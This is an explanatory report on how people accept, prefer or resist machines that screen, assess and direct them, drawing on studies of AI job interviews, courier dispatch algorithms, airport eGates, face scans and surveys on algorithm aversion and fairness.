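# Public acceptance of machines that screen, assess and direct people, and the gradual delegation of authority to them

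## Machines that screen, assess and direct people: the basic terms

Public authorities, employers and online platforms use machines to make or prepare decisions about individual people, such as whether a traveller may pass, what impression an applicant made, or which job a worker does next. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and engineers study how people respond to these machines, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things. Almost every case involves a decision subject and an operator. The decision subject is the person whom the machine screens, assesses or directs. The operator is the official, manager or employee who works with the machine's output and may overrule it.

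Many travellers at British airports and ports clear the border through an eGate, an automatic barrier with a camera and a passport reader. The UK government counted more than 290 eGates in *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use eGates*. The gate compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph, then either opens or sends the traveller to an officer of Border Force, the agency that runs the border. In October 2026 the Home Office began introducing a version that needs no passport. According to *Contactless EGates* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the traveller has a photograph taken, the system checks it against immigration, travel and passport records, and the gate opens if the system finds no problem.

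The second case is a job interview. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, some of whom were interviewed by a voice agent called "Anna AI". A voice agent combines a language model, which composes each reply, with software that recognises and produces speech. Anna AI disclosed at the start that it was artificial, followed the same interview guide as the firm's human recruiters and adapted its replies to what the applicant said. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

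The third is a delivery app run by Wolt, a Helsinki company. *Algorithmic Transparency*, Wolt's own account of its software as of February 2024, describes an algorithm that matches each order to a self-employed courier who is online, close enough, on a suitable vehicle and trained for any special goods. The algorithm offers the job to one courier at a time and shows the distance and minimum pay. If the courier does not answer within 30 to 60 seconds, the algorithm offers the job to the next one. Wolt states that refusing carries no penalty.

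The eGate screens people, which means it sorts them against a criterion, usually into those who may go on and those who need a closer look. The voice agent helps assess people, either by judging how good they or their work are or by gathering the evidence for that judgement. The courier app directs people by telling them what to do next. Researchers use the term algorithmic management for the wider practice in which software also monitors, evaluates, pays or dismisses workers. One product can combine several roles. Wolt's app mostly directs couriers, but it also screens them by asking for a selfie from time to time and comparing it with their identity document.

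The distinction matters because it affects whether people notice a mistake and what they can do about it. A traveller knows at once when the gate stops her, and an officer is there to sort it out. An applicant who does badly in an interview because the software got her words wrong may never learn why she received no offer. A courier can often see that an instruction is poor, and Wolt says its couriers can ignore such instructions.

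### Four degrees of involvement

Whatever its role, a machine can have more or less of the decision. Four degrees cover most arrangements:

1. The machine advises. It supplies information or a score, and a person works out the decision.
2. The machine recommends and a person signs. It proposes a particular outcome, which takes effect only when a person approves it.
3. The machine decides and a person hears appeals. The outcome takes effect at once, and a person looks at it only if someone objects.
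4. The machine decides alone. No person approves the outcome beforehand or reviews it afterwards.

An important difference between the degrees is who has to make an effort. Under the first, the person must reach a view. Under the second, a view is already on the screen, and disagreeing with it takes extra time. Under the third, the decision subject has to notice that something went wrong and find grounds for saying so. A participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) pointed out the difficulty: "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Border Force warns travellers in *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* that, for national security reasons, it may not always be able to explain in detail why a gate did not let them through.

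The four degrees simplify a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for people and computers that jointly control undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, suggests one, carries it out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time. At the highest level, the computer acts on its own and ignores the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level.

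Both schemes describe an operator and a machine, such as a submersible, so neither includes a decision subject who might appeal. The third degree in the list above comes from administrative practice instead.

The stages are still useful because real systems rarely operate at one level throughout. The voice agent took over a large part of information gathering, the interview, and left the decision to the recruiter. It issued no verdict, so it sits at the first degree or short of it. The eGate's level depends on whether it opens. When it does, the machine has completed all four stages and admitted the traveller, with an officer watching a screen. If it stays shut, the machine has only passed the case to a person, without refusing entry. Wolt's algorithm picks the courier for each offer, and the company describes no dispatcher who approves the match, so the offer is a fourth-degree decision,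 though the courier can decline the job.

Automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as Parasuraman and colleagues put it. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2023), a report by UK border inspectors, describes three jobs around the gates. A roving officer watches the queue, a monitoring officer supervises the gates through a computer screen and has some ability to intervene, and a referrals officer deals face to face with people the gates do not accept. Only the referrals officer still does something like the traditional work of a passport desk. Watching a machine that is nearly always right takes a different skill, and the inspectors found that distractions and poor equipment made it harder.

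### Acceptance, preference, deference and legitimacy

Reports that "people trust AI" or "people reject AI" usually run together four attitudes, which can come apart within a single person.

Acceptance is willingness to be subject to a machine's decision, whether or not one would have chosen it. Preference is choosing the machine over a human when both are on offer. The interview experiment measured something close to each, with the qualification that the machine conducted the interview and a human made the decision. Jabarian and Henkel assigned applicants at random to a human interviewer, to the AI, or to a free choice between them. In the AI-led interviews, 5% of applicants broke off because they were unwilling to speak to an AI. Where applicants had the choice, 78% took the AI and so 22% took the human. Since chance alone separated the groups, the gap between 5% and 22% suggests that something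 like one applicant in six would have picked a human if asked, yet went along with the machine when nobody asked. These people accepted without preferring. (The estimate is rough: the two percentages may not have quite the same base, and some unwilling applicants may have dropped out without giving a reason.)

Deference is following a machine's judgement or instruction in place of one's own. For example, a courier defers when he knows a restaurant is always late with its orders but rides there anyway because the app offered him the job. He may still much prefer a human dispatcher he could argue with. Deferring can be reasonable, since the app may have information he lacks. It becomes over-reliance when the machine is wrong. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the habit of acting on a machine's cue without checking it.

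Legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a decision-maker has the right to decide. In late 2019, Woodruff and colleagues held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to consider machine decisions in medicine, hiring, credit and policing. Some participants were content for a camera to fine a driver for running a red light or parking in a prohibited spot, with no explanation and no human judge, because the facts seemed beyond dispute. But participants objected to a credit-scoring system that gave no reasons, calling it, among other things, "too authoritarian". Several worried that even a 95% accurate system would leave them among the 5% it gets wrong, with no way to show the error.

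A driver may consider a red-light camera legitimate and still prefer a police officer, who might be persuaded to let him off. This is legitimacy without preference. Woodruff and colleagues call what the driver misses negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. A borrower may consider an unexplained credit score illegitimate but submit to it because every lender uses one, which is acceptance without legitimacy. An applicant may choose the AI interviewer because she expects to come across better, while believing that no firm should interview people this way. This is preference without legitimacy, and her choice would still count toward the 78%.

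### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers learn about these attitudes from survey answers, real choices and observed behaviour. The results can look contradictory, as in hiring.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, surveyed 1,919 job seekers in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented options whose features vary independently, to measure how much each feature affects people's choices. Each respondent chose between hiring systems eight times. Human involvement affected their choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. This preference for human involvement seems at odds with the 78% in the Philippines who chose to speak to a machine.

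Much of the conflict arises because the two groups were choosing different things. Wang and colleagues asked about a setting in which automated systems often reject an application before any human reads it. In the Philippine experiment, applicants knew that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision in every condition, so they were choosing only who would interview them. The 78% is therefore good evidence that people will choose a machine as interviewer, but weak evidence that they want one to make the hiring decision. The two groups also came from different countries and sought different kinds of work, and neither study can rule out that these differences explain part of the conflict.

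Even when they address the same question, the methods have different weaknesses. A survey answer has no consequences for the respondent and often concerns something they have never encountered. Woodruff and colleagues caution that their participants, who mostly did not see the scenarios as common in their daily lives, might have reacted differently to familiar experiences. But only through surveys and interviews can researchers ask about systems that do not exist yet, or learn whether people consider a system legitimate, which clicks and signatures do not reveal.

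The interview experiment recorded real choices, with real stakes, on a large scale. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that 67,056 applications were randomised and 53,660 of them went straight to the human or the AI condition, which leaves about 13,400 with a choice. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* mentions several reasons for choosing the AI, including perceived fairness, a more standardised interview and the convenience of an interviewer that is always available. The choice can also be strategic. Applicants who picked the AI had lower language and analytical test scores than those who picked a human, and in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi treat the choice as a bet on the format in which the applicant expects to look stronger. If they are right, the 78% figure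 partly reflects tactics, though it is hard to say how much.

Observed behaviour is whether people stay in the interview, take the job or follow the instruction when nobody offers them an alternative. It is the natural measure of acceptance and deference. Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants accepted job offers at similar rates after AI and human interviews, which is evidence against a hidden backlash. But behaviour does not show why people act as they do. Someone who needs work will sit through an interview she resents. Wolt's time limit creates a similar ambiguity, because an automatic rejection can mean either that a courier disliked the offer or that he had not looked at his phone.

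It also matters whether the people answering operate the machine or are subject to its decisions. Recruiters at the Philippine firm were operators. Chicago Booth reports that about 60% of them expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality, and about half expected the people hired through it to leave sooner. Retention in fact rose. The recruiters' doubts may have reflected professional knowledge or concern for a part of their job that the machine was taking over, but the forecasts don't distinguish between the two. Applicants had other things at stake, and most of those with a choice chose the AI interviewer. Operators can also depart from a machine's recommendations, which decision subjects cannot do. Jabarian and Henkel cite research in which judges frequently departed from AI recommendations.

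Bystanders, the third group, neither work with the system nor face its decisions, and they make up most of the sample in a typical opinion poll. A bystander can consider the system's average accuracy without pressure, while a decision subject has only her own case. A poll of bystanders is reasonable evidence of whether the public would support a law, but poor evidence of whether applicants will walk out of interviews.

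### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, given by law, contract or rules. Real authority is actual control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right.

Economists have modelled how formal authority can separate from actual control over decisions, and the delivery platform Glovo's account of its dispatch algorithm shows this separation. Glovo's *Hi, this is Jarvis* says that technology lets the algorithm "take charge of this whole process", and then that the algorithm "doesn't make any decisions" because it follows parameters set in advance. Both statements can be true, because Glovo keeps the formal authority and chooses the parameters, while the algorithm selects the courier for each order before any manager looks at it.

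The interview experiment is less clear-cut. The recruiters held the formal right to hire throughout and used it. But when the AI interviewed applicants, it chose the follow-up questions and so shaped a good part of the evidence the recruiters used. The recruiters seem to have noticed the difference. Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters gave these applicants higher interview scores than those they had interviewed themselves, but then relied less on the scores and more on the language test.

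## Why people choose a machine or a human to decide about them

Much of the research on human and machine judgement starts from two seemingly contradictory findings. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed people forecasts from a statistical model, a human, both or neither, then let them choose whose forecasts would earn them money. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less inclined to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise the estimate. People moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

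Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm less weight than a human who is no more accurate, while algorithm appreciation means giving the algorithm more weight. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, add a softer form of aversion, in which people prefer a human in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Many surveys of people subject to decisions can detect only this softer form.

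The people in both experiments were using a forecast, much as a recruiter uses a test score, and wanted it to be right. People who are being judged may want other things. For example, a driver who contests a ticket for running a stop sign might prefer a less accurate judge if she didn't stop.

### Accuracy, price, speed and defaults

The simplest reason to choose a machine is that it may be right more often. Formulas tend to predict better than people, including experts. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) attributes this partly to consistency and partly to the fact that algorithms often lack the biases of human reasoning.

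Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, tested whether people choose on that basis when the decision is about them. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and collected 3,971 usable responses. Each respondent read one of four stories, about winning a coffee-shop gift card, getting a bank loan, joining a clinical trial or contesting a fine for rolling through a stop sign. The survey assigned the decision at random to a human or an algorithm. Respondents then learned how the two compared on error rate, speed and money, and could keep the one they were assigned or switch to the other.

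*When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a Brookings summary by the two lawyers of their own results, reports that 74% of respondents chose the more accurate option when one had a high error rate and the other a low one. The share choosing the algorithm rose from 43% to 61% when it offered better financial terms, such as a $200 fine instead of the human judge's $300. Money could also make up for errors. When respondents had to choose between an algorithm they knew to be error-prone and a human of unknown accuracy, 42% chose the algorithm if it was cheaper, compared with 26% if it was not. Speed had a smaller effect, with 57% choosing the algorithm when it was faster than the human and 48% when it was equally fast.

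The random starting assignment affected people's choices slightly more than price did. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, while 42% of those who started with the human switched to it, a gap of 20 percentage points. Whoever runs a system sets its default, so if an airport directs everyone to the gates and opens a staffed desk only on request, much of the apparent preference for the gates will come from that default.

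Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm, and Bambauer and Risch conclude that people are more receptive to algorithms than legal scholars suppose. But the algorithm was cheaper in about half the cases and faster in about half, while the human was never cheaper or faster. With price and speed equal, the algorithm's share fell to 38%. When respondents knew nothing about error rates and the terms were otherwise the same, 65% picked the human. They may have assumed that humans make fewer mistakes, but that would not fully explain the preference, because 60% still picked the human when both had a low error rate. The 52.2% is a reasonable estimate of how people choose when the algorithm is often cheaper or faster, but it overstates how many would choose the algorithm on equal terms.

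Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, measured how much better an algorithm has to be to overcome this preference. They gave about 9,000 Americans a conjoint experiment about either bail or bank loans. Respondents compared pairs of decision-makers on the crime or default rate that resulted from wrongly releasing defendants or granting loans, and on how often each wrongly jailed, or refused loans to, white people and members of minorities. Some pairs set a human against an algorithm, with performance figures drawn from the same distributions so that neither had an advantage on average. Respondents were still more likely to choose the human, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 for loans. In the bail scenario, an algorithm needed a crime rate about 8 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical human's to be equally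 likely to be chosen.

These averages combine groups with opposite preferences. In the bail scenario, a third of respondents believed that real-world algorithms are both fairer than humans and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Another 40% believed the same of humans, and chose the human 63% of the time. All of them saw the performance figures, which should have made their general beliefs irrelevant. Perhaps they did not fully believe the figures, or perhaps people who simply prefer one kind of decision-maker tend to believe that it performs better.

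### Impartiality and not being judged

People often consider machines impartial because a program cannot dislike anyone, although an algorithm can carry over bias from its data. If people choose machines for their impartiality, they should choose them more often when they might face discrimination. Two studies tested this prediction, with opposite results.

Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, ran four experiments with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore. Participants imagined having COVID-19 symptoms and choosing between a hospital where a doctor decided which patients got priority and one where an algorithm did. Some participants, selected at random, first read about inequality in who was catching the disease or dying of it. In the first experiment, the text added that white doctors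 tend to under-diagnose African American patients. On a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm), Black participants averaged 3.09 if they had read the text and 2.02 if they had not. White participants averaged 2.40 and 2.06, respectively.

The fourth experiment made participants choose between a doctor and an algorithm, and did not mention doctors' bias. The algorithm was chosen by 19% of those who had not read the text about inequality and 26% of those who had, so about three-quarters of the readers still chose the doctor. Among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants, the shares choosing the algorithm were 21% without the text and 33% with it. Among white participants they were 17% and 20%, a difference that could easily have been chance. The experiment could not establish that the two groups reacted differently, though the pattern matches the earlier experiments.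 In two of the four experiments, the overall effect also falls short of conventional statistical significance if the analysis includes the people the researchers excluded, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. The evidence is therefore only suggestive, and the effect is modest. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports a similar result from seven smaller experiments, in which people who blamed inequality on external causes became keener on algorithms.

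Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested the same idea with real money. Their 212 participants, nearly all students, came from the University of Hamburg's subject pool. Most earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle from an intelligence test, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then put them in pairs, and each member chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. The person was uninvolved and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm was built on a survey of 506 people about what they considered fair in each situation. For example, where one player had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76% of the survey respondents had left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did the same with 76% probability.

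To create room for bias, the researchers had first asked everyone to pick a favourite from two paintings, since even a choice this trivial can lead people to favour those who chose alike. Players chose the algorithm 63.25% of the time in the version of the experiment where the picks were secret, and 63.89% in the version where the players and the human decision-maker knew them. Players who shared the human's taste, and could hope for favours, chose the algorithm about as often (63%) as those who had reason to fear the human (65%).

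So most participants wanted the algorithm, but not because they feared bias. The conflict with Bigman and colleagues' findings is smaller than it appears. A stranger's taste in paintings is a much weaker reason to fear discrimination than death rates in a pandemic. Chugunova and Luhan also calculated that their sample could reliably detect a medium-sized effect, so they may have missed one as small as the seven-point shift in the hospital experiment. Their result shows that a majority can prefer an algorithm without worrying about bias, but not how people react when they or people like them have experienced it. Experiments on allocating scarce resources point to the same distinction. Laypeople considered AI more capable of impartiality than humans, but still preferred a human to decide until the researchers drew their attention to human bias.

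Impartiality may matter more to people who live with the decisions every day. In the 2022 working paper that preceded their article, Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Some workers got their lists of items to collect from a computer terminal, and others got them from a human manager. The workers who used the terminal thought their lists were fairer and worked almost 20% more efficiently.

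Some people may prefer a machine because it has no opinion of them, which could be why some passengers would rather walk through a body scanner than have an officer search them by hand. The survey evidence for this is thin. Bambauer and Risch told some respondents that the decision-maker would see private records, such as credit or health data. If people dreaded human judgement of their private lives, this should have made them more likely to choose the algorithm, but it made no significant difference. In their Brookings article, they suggest that opposing preferences cancelled out, with some people preferring an algorithm because it doesn't moralise and others preferring a human who can read an embarrassing fact with sympathy. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that few respondents cared.

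### Being heard, being an individual and having someone who answers

People hope a human will listen and perhaps bend a rule for someone with a good reason. This negotiability, which Woodruff and colleagues describe, is harder to put in a table of attributes than an error rate or a price. Benjamin Chen and colleagues, whose work on "robot court" Bambauer and Risch cite, found that people consider proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before a machine, but that the gap narrows if the machine judge holds a hearing. People may therefore value a human judge partly for the hearing, and a machine could provide something like one.

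A human may also notice what is unusual about a case. Chugunova and Luhan report that Longoni and colleagues (2019), studying medical recommendations, found that people think algorithms ignore the unique features of individuals, and that Newman and colleagues (2020) found that people consider algorithmic decisions about promotion and performance reductionist. Ignoring individual features can also make decisions impartial. The sociologist Max Weber saw a benefit of bureaucracy in officials deciding "without regard for persons", and an algorithm carries this further than any clerk. A rule that prevents a clerk from marking down an applicant because of her accent also prevents him from excusing a two-year gap in her employment caused by illness. Whether an applicant wants the clerk to have discretion depends on whether she expects it to help or hurt her.

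People may also want a person who has to answer for the outcome. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave 5,904 people scenarios in which either a human or a machine had acted, and found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. If people expect this, they have a practical reason to prefer a human, because the officer at the desk is easier to complain to than the director of the agency. But the study measured whom people blame, so applying it to whom they choose is a guess. The job seekers studied by Wang and colleagues valued human involvement, which could reflect a wish for someone answerable or, equally well, a wish to be heard.

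In the Hamburg experiment, Chugunova and Luhan also asked participants to rate each decision once they had seen it. Participants mostly chose the algorithm, but they were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, whatever those decisions gave them. They were most upset by redistributions that followed no recognisable principle, such as equal shares for all or a reward for effort. They tolerated decisions that departed from their own idea of fairness as long as some principle could explain them. The algorithm settled luck, effort and talent tokens by separate draws, so 13% of its decisions fitted no single principle, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. A better algorithm would avoid that fault, but participants were still slightly more satisfied with human decisions after the researchers allowed for it.

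People choose a decision-maker based on what they expect from it, but they judge the decision by the outcome they got and whether they can make sense of it. A high rate of take-up therefore may not mean that people approve of the decisions they receive.

### Why the studies disagree

The broadest evidence comes from Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), whose *On Preferring People to Algorithms* asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, typically with a serious risk attached. Strong majorities in every country preferred a human to an algorithm. Some respondents first read a brief note. A note on the human's expertise increased the majority by 3 percentage points, while a note on the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11. Reading both reduced it by 8 points, the sum of the separate effects.

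Two years earlier, two of the same researchers, Sunstein and Reisch, had found much less resistance in a preliminary study, *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023). People who knew nothing about either option split about equally, and a short account of the algorithm's data moved many of them towards it. The 2025 study has better samples and is the safer guide to opinion about risky decisions. In both studies, people responded more to information about the algorithm than to information about the human, perhaps because they already have a fair idea of what a doctor or a judge knows.

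Differences in what respondents know explain some of the conflict between other studies too. Bambauer and Risch often told people that the algorithm was cheaper or faster, and got a narrow majority for it. Bansak and Paulson supplied the same kind of performance figures for both options, and found only a moderate lean towards the human. Kaiser and colleagues' baseline respondents had nothing to go on, and leaned heavily towards the human. Personal experience can do more than a note. Among people whose past dealings with algorithms had been positive, the preference for humans reversed once they also read about the data. (The researchers observed this experience and did not assign it, so people who already liked algorithms may just have used them more.)

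The human on offer also differed between studies. Kaiser and colleagues' notes described a human with expertise. Chugunova and Luhan offered an untrained, anonymous stranger who was told only to be fair and was paid the same whatever he decided, while their algorithm condensed the views of 506 people. Participants might reasonably have preferred that algorithm for the same reason one might prefer a jury to a single juror. Chugunova and Luhan considered this explanation and found that cautious participants were no more likely than others to choose the algorithm, which counts somewhat against it. But a participant doesn't need to be especially cautious to think that 506 opinions are better than one. The applicants in the Philippines were choosing only an interviewer.

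Some surveys don't include a human decision-maker as an option. For example, Magistro and co-authors asked 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries which reasons for using algorithms in government they supported, and 55.6% supported most of the reasons. Someone who approves of a tax office using software to save money may still want a person to handle her own return.

The task matters as well. In the research that Chugunova and Luhan review, people willingly hand analytical tasks to an algorithm, are more reluctant to hand over social ones, and object most to machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018) found such objections even when the machine's decision turned out well for those affected. Woodruff and colleagues' participants accepted a red-light camera, which only had to establish a fact.

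Most of the Hamburg students chose the algorithm, although on this account they should have chosen the human, because dividing money fairly is a moral question with no correct answer. It may help to explain this that the researchers described the algorithm as applying what several hundred people considered fair, which turns the moral question into something close to a factual one about what most people think. Fewer students might have chosen the algorithm if the researchers had claimed that it could determine what fairness requires.

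The line between factual and moral tasks may also explain an inconsistency in Bambauer and Risch's results. They report that people turn to humans as the stakes rise, and 56% did want a human to decide on a traffic fine, while 56% wanted an algorithm to award a coffee gift card. But 58% wanted the algorithm to decide on a bank loan, which matters more than a gift card. Creditworthiness sounds like something to calculate. The traffic case involved judging whether a driver who had almost stopped, as most drivers do, deserved a fine, and a driver in that position would want someone to hear her excuse.

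### Who gains from equal treatment

People with the same facts can reasonably choose differently because the machine changes their chances in different ways. Suppose that customs officers at an airport stop 3% of travellers on average but 6% of those from one group, and that a machine would stop 4% of every group. For simplicity, suppose also that smuggling is equally rare in every group and that the officers and the machine catch equally many smugglers, so almost every stop is a nuisance to an innocent person.

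The officers' rate for everyone else depends on the size of the group. If the group makes up a share *g* of travellers, and *r* is the percentage of other travellers whom officers stop, then 6*g* + *r*(1 − *g*) = 3. For a group that makes up a fifth of travellers, *r* comes to 2.25%. Out of 10,000 travellers, the numbers are these:

| | Officers stop | Machine stops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 members of the group | 120 (6%) | 80 (4%) | 40 fewer |
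| 8,000 other travellers | 180 (2.25%) | 320 (4%) | 140 more |
| All 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 400 (4%) | 100 more |

If the machine takes over, a group member's risk of being stopped falls by a third, while everyone else's rises by more than three-quarters. Changing the size of the group alters the figures but not the direction, because everyone else's rate, *r*, is always below 3% when the group's rate is 6%. If travellers voted only on their own risk of being stopped, four-fifths would choose the officers and one-fifth the machine. A pollster might then report that the public is averse to algorithms, even though those who chose the machine would like algorithms no more than anyone else.

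The result also depends on which numbers people see. A member of the group who knows only the averages, 3% and 4%, would choose the officers against her own interest. In their hospital experiments, Bigman and colleagues gave participants the kind of information she lacks. The disadvantaged groups responded most, at least in the first two experiments.

A traveller outside the group might accept a higher risk for herself because she thinks unequal treatment is wrong. Bansak and Paulson's results suggest that few people would accept much more risk for this reason. They defined unfairness as the gap between the rates at which a decision-maker wrongly jailed or refused white and minority people. This gap influenced respondents' choices less than anything else the study varied. In the bail scenario, respondents valued closing a gap of 20 percentage points only as much as lowering both error rates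 by 3 points. Yet when asked directly, 26% named fairness as their top priority for bail, more than the 20% who named avoiding wrongful detention. Respondents had to subtract one rate from the other to find the gap, so they may have overlooked it, although graduates and people who took longer over the survey gave it no more weight.

In that study, Republicans favoured human decision-makers on bail by 12.7 percentage points and Democrats by 4.5. On average, respondents minded errors against minorities more than errors against white people. This difference was especially large among non-white respondents and Democrats, and absent among Republicans.

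People disagree more when an algorithm goes beyond equal treatment. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), people of every political leaning, race and gender approved of fair algorithms and condemned ones that favoured historically privileged groups. They split over algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups. For hiring, liberals rated these as highly as fair ones, while conservatives considered them as unfair as discriminatory ones. Democrats and Republicans also differ on how much accuracy an algorithm should give up for fairness. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (2025), respondents chose between a fairer algorithm and a more accurate one. Democrats preferred the fairer algorithm unless it lost 20% of its accuracy, while Republicans preferred the more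 accurate one unless the loss was only 5%, when they were indifferent.

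## Security screening by machines

At an airport, several machines may screen the same traveller in turn. The usual steps are checking identity, selecting some travellers for an extra search, scanning the body, scanning bags and resolving any alarms. Each step clears most travellers and sends a few on to an officer.

### From the identity check to the search

At Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints in more than 250 US airports, travellers look into a camera during the identity check, according to AARP's *Can You Refuse a Face Scan at the Airport?* Software compares the live face with the photo on the traveller's identity document, and an officer sitting behind the camera takes over if they don't match. In a newer lane, Touchless ID, travellers don't show a document. The software instead searches a gallery of passport and visa photos for the traveller's face, and the officer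 lets her through. The Spokesman-Review's *TSA's faster PreCheck lane is expanding to more airports* reported in January 2026 that TSA planned to extend this lane from 28 airports to 65 by the spring.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection also uses the gallery method. For each flight or voyage, the agency builds a gallery from photos the government already holds of the people due to travel (*Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens*, 2025). If the system finds no match, an officer or airline employee checks the passport by hand, and on arrival an officer may also take fingerprints. A match establishes who the traveller is, but an officer still decides whether she may enter.

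Software often selects travellers for an extra search before they reach the airport, by comparing their details with government watch lists. Others may be selected at random or because an officer suspects them. In every case, an officer carries out the search.

Current body scanners mostly use radio waves. Software marks any suspicious spot on a generic outline of a person, and an officer pats down that part of the body. Passengers can ask for a private room, as AFAR's *Opt out of Facial Scans, Request a Private Screening* advises.

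Software for screening cabin bags draws a frame around any part of the X-ray image that might contain explosives. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes two ways of handling such an alarm. A screener can examine the image and dismiss the alarm on the screen, or the bag can go straight to a search, in which case the alarm alone determines that the bag will be opened. Newer software also looks for other prohibited items. The guidebook *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for screening airport workers and recommends keeping a person involved in its decisions.

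Resolving alarms is still largely manual work. Officers open bags, swab them for traces of explosives, pat people down and compare faces with passports. Officers therefore check a machine's alarms, but often not its all-clears. At many checkpoints, though, a screener looks at every bag image, including those without an alarm.

### Who can refuse a face scan

Whether a traveller can refuse a face scan depends on her citizenship and on which agency is scanning her. Since 26 December 2025, the US border agency has had the power to photograph all non-citizens entering or leaving the country, including permanent residents. US citizens can decline and show their documents instead. Non-citizens who refuse may be denied entry, according to NTD's *DHS Expands Facial Recognition to All US Ports of Entry*. Face checks on arrival were already widespread when the agency published the rule in October 2025.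 Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025) reported that 57 airports were piloting checks on departure. The agency expected to take three to five years to cover arrivals and departures at every commercial airport and seaport. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, also makes a face image a condition of entry for most short-stay visitors from outside the EU.

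TSA's face scan at checkpoints is voluntary for everyone. TSA tells travelers who decline, "You will not lose your place in line," on signs reproduced in NewsNation's *Can you decline to have your photo taken at a TSA checkpoint?* The right to decline has rested on agency policy. When three senators tried to write it into law, TSA opposed the effort, according to two people who spoke to Politico for *TSA fought proposal to require facial recognition opt-outs at airports*.

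Many travellers may not know they can opt out of facial recognition. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, collected 420 scorecards from domestic travellers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), officers had not told 99% of these travellers that they could opt out, and half reported seeing no sign. Of those who opted out, 67% reported bad treatment, such as verbal abuse or what felt like extra scrutiny.

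The group gathered the scorecards through a campaign that told people about their right to refuse, so the respondents were probably more critical of face scans than the average passenger. The 67% could therefore be well above the true rate. This bias is less likely to explain the 99%, because whether an officer mentioned the option depends little on the traveller's opinions. The 99% also means that a low refusal rate would be poor evidence of acceptance, since a traveller who doesn't know she can refuse shows little agreement by looking into the camera.

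### What travellers say they accept

Body scanners receive the strongest approval. Mitchener-Nissen, Bowers and Chetty (2012), in *Public Attitudes to Airports Security*, found that more than 90% of their UK respondents accepted scanners and more than 80% preferred them to pat-downs, which they considered slower and more intrusive. Reading information about the scanners made people more favourable towards them, and those who had also been through a scan were the most likely to choose one. The information described scanners that used weak X-rays, and with that generation of machines an officer typically inspected an image of the passenger's body. The respondents were therefore choosing between two kinds of human inspection, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they wanted software to judge them.

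In an experiment reported in *Perceptions and Affective Responses to Alternative Risk-Based Airport Security*, Nguyen and John (2017) asked American air travellers to rate conventional screening and a risk-based alternative, and varied how the alternative selected people for enhanced screening. The travellers considered conventional screening safer and fairer but less convenient. They reacted differently to different selection procedures, but didn't mind whether a human or a computer carried out an equivalent procedure.

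This indifference is unusual. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch found strong majorities for human decision-makers across ten other decisions. One explanation is that an officer who picks people for a search doesn't give them a hearing first, so a traveller loses little if a computer chooses instead.

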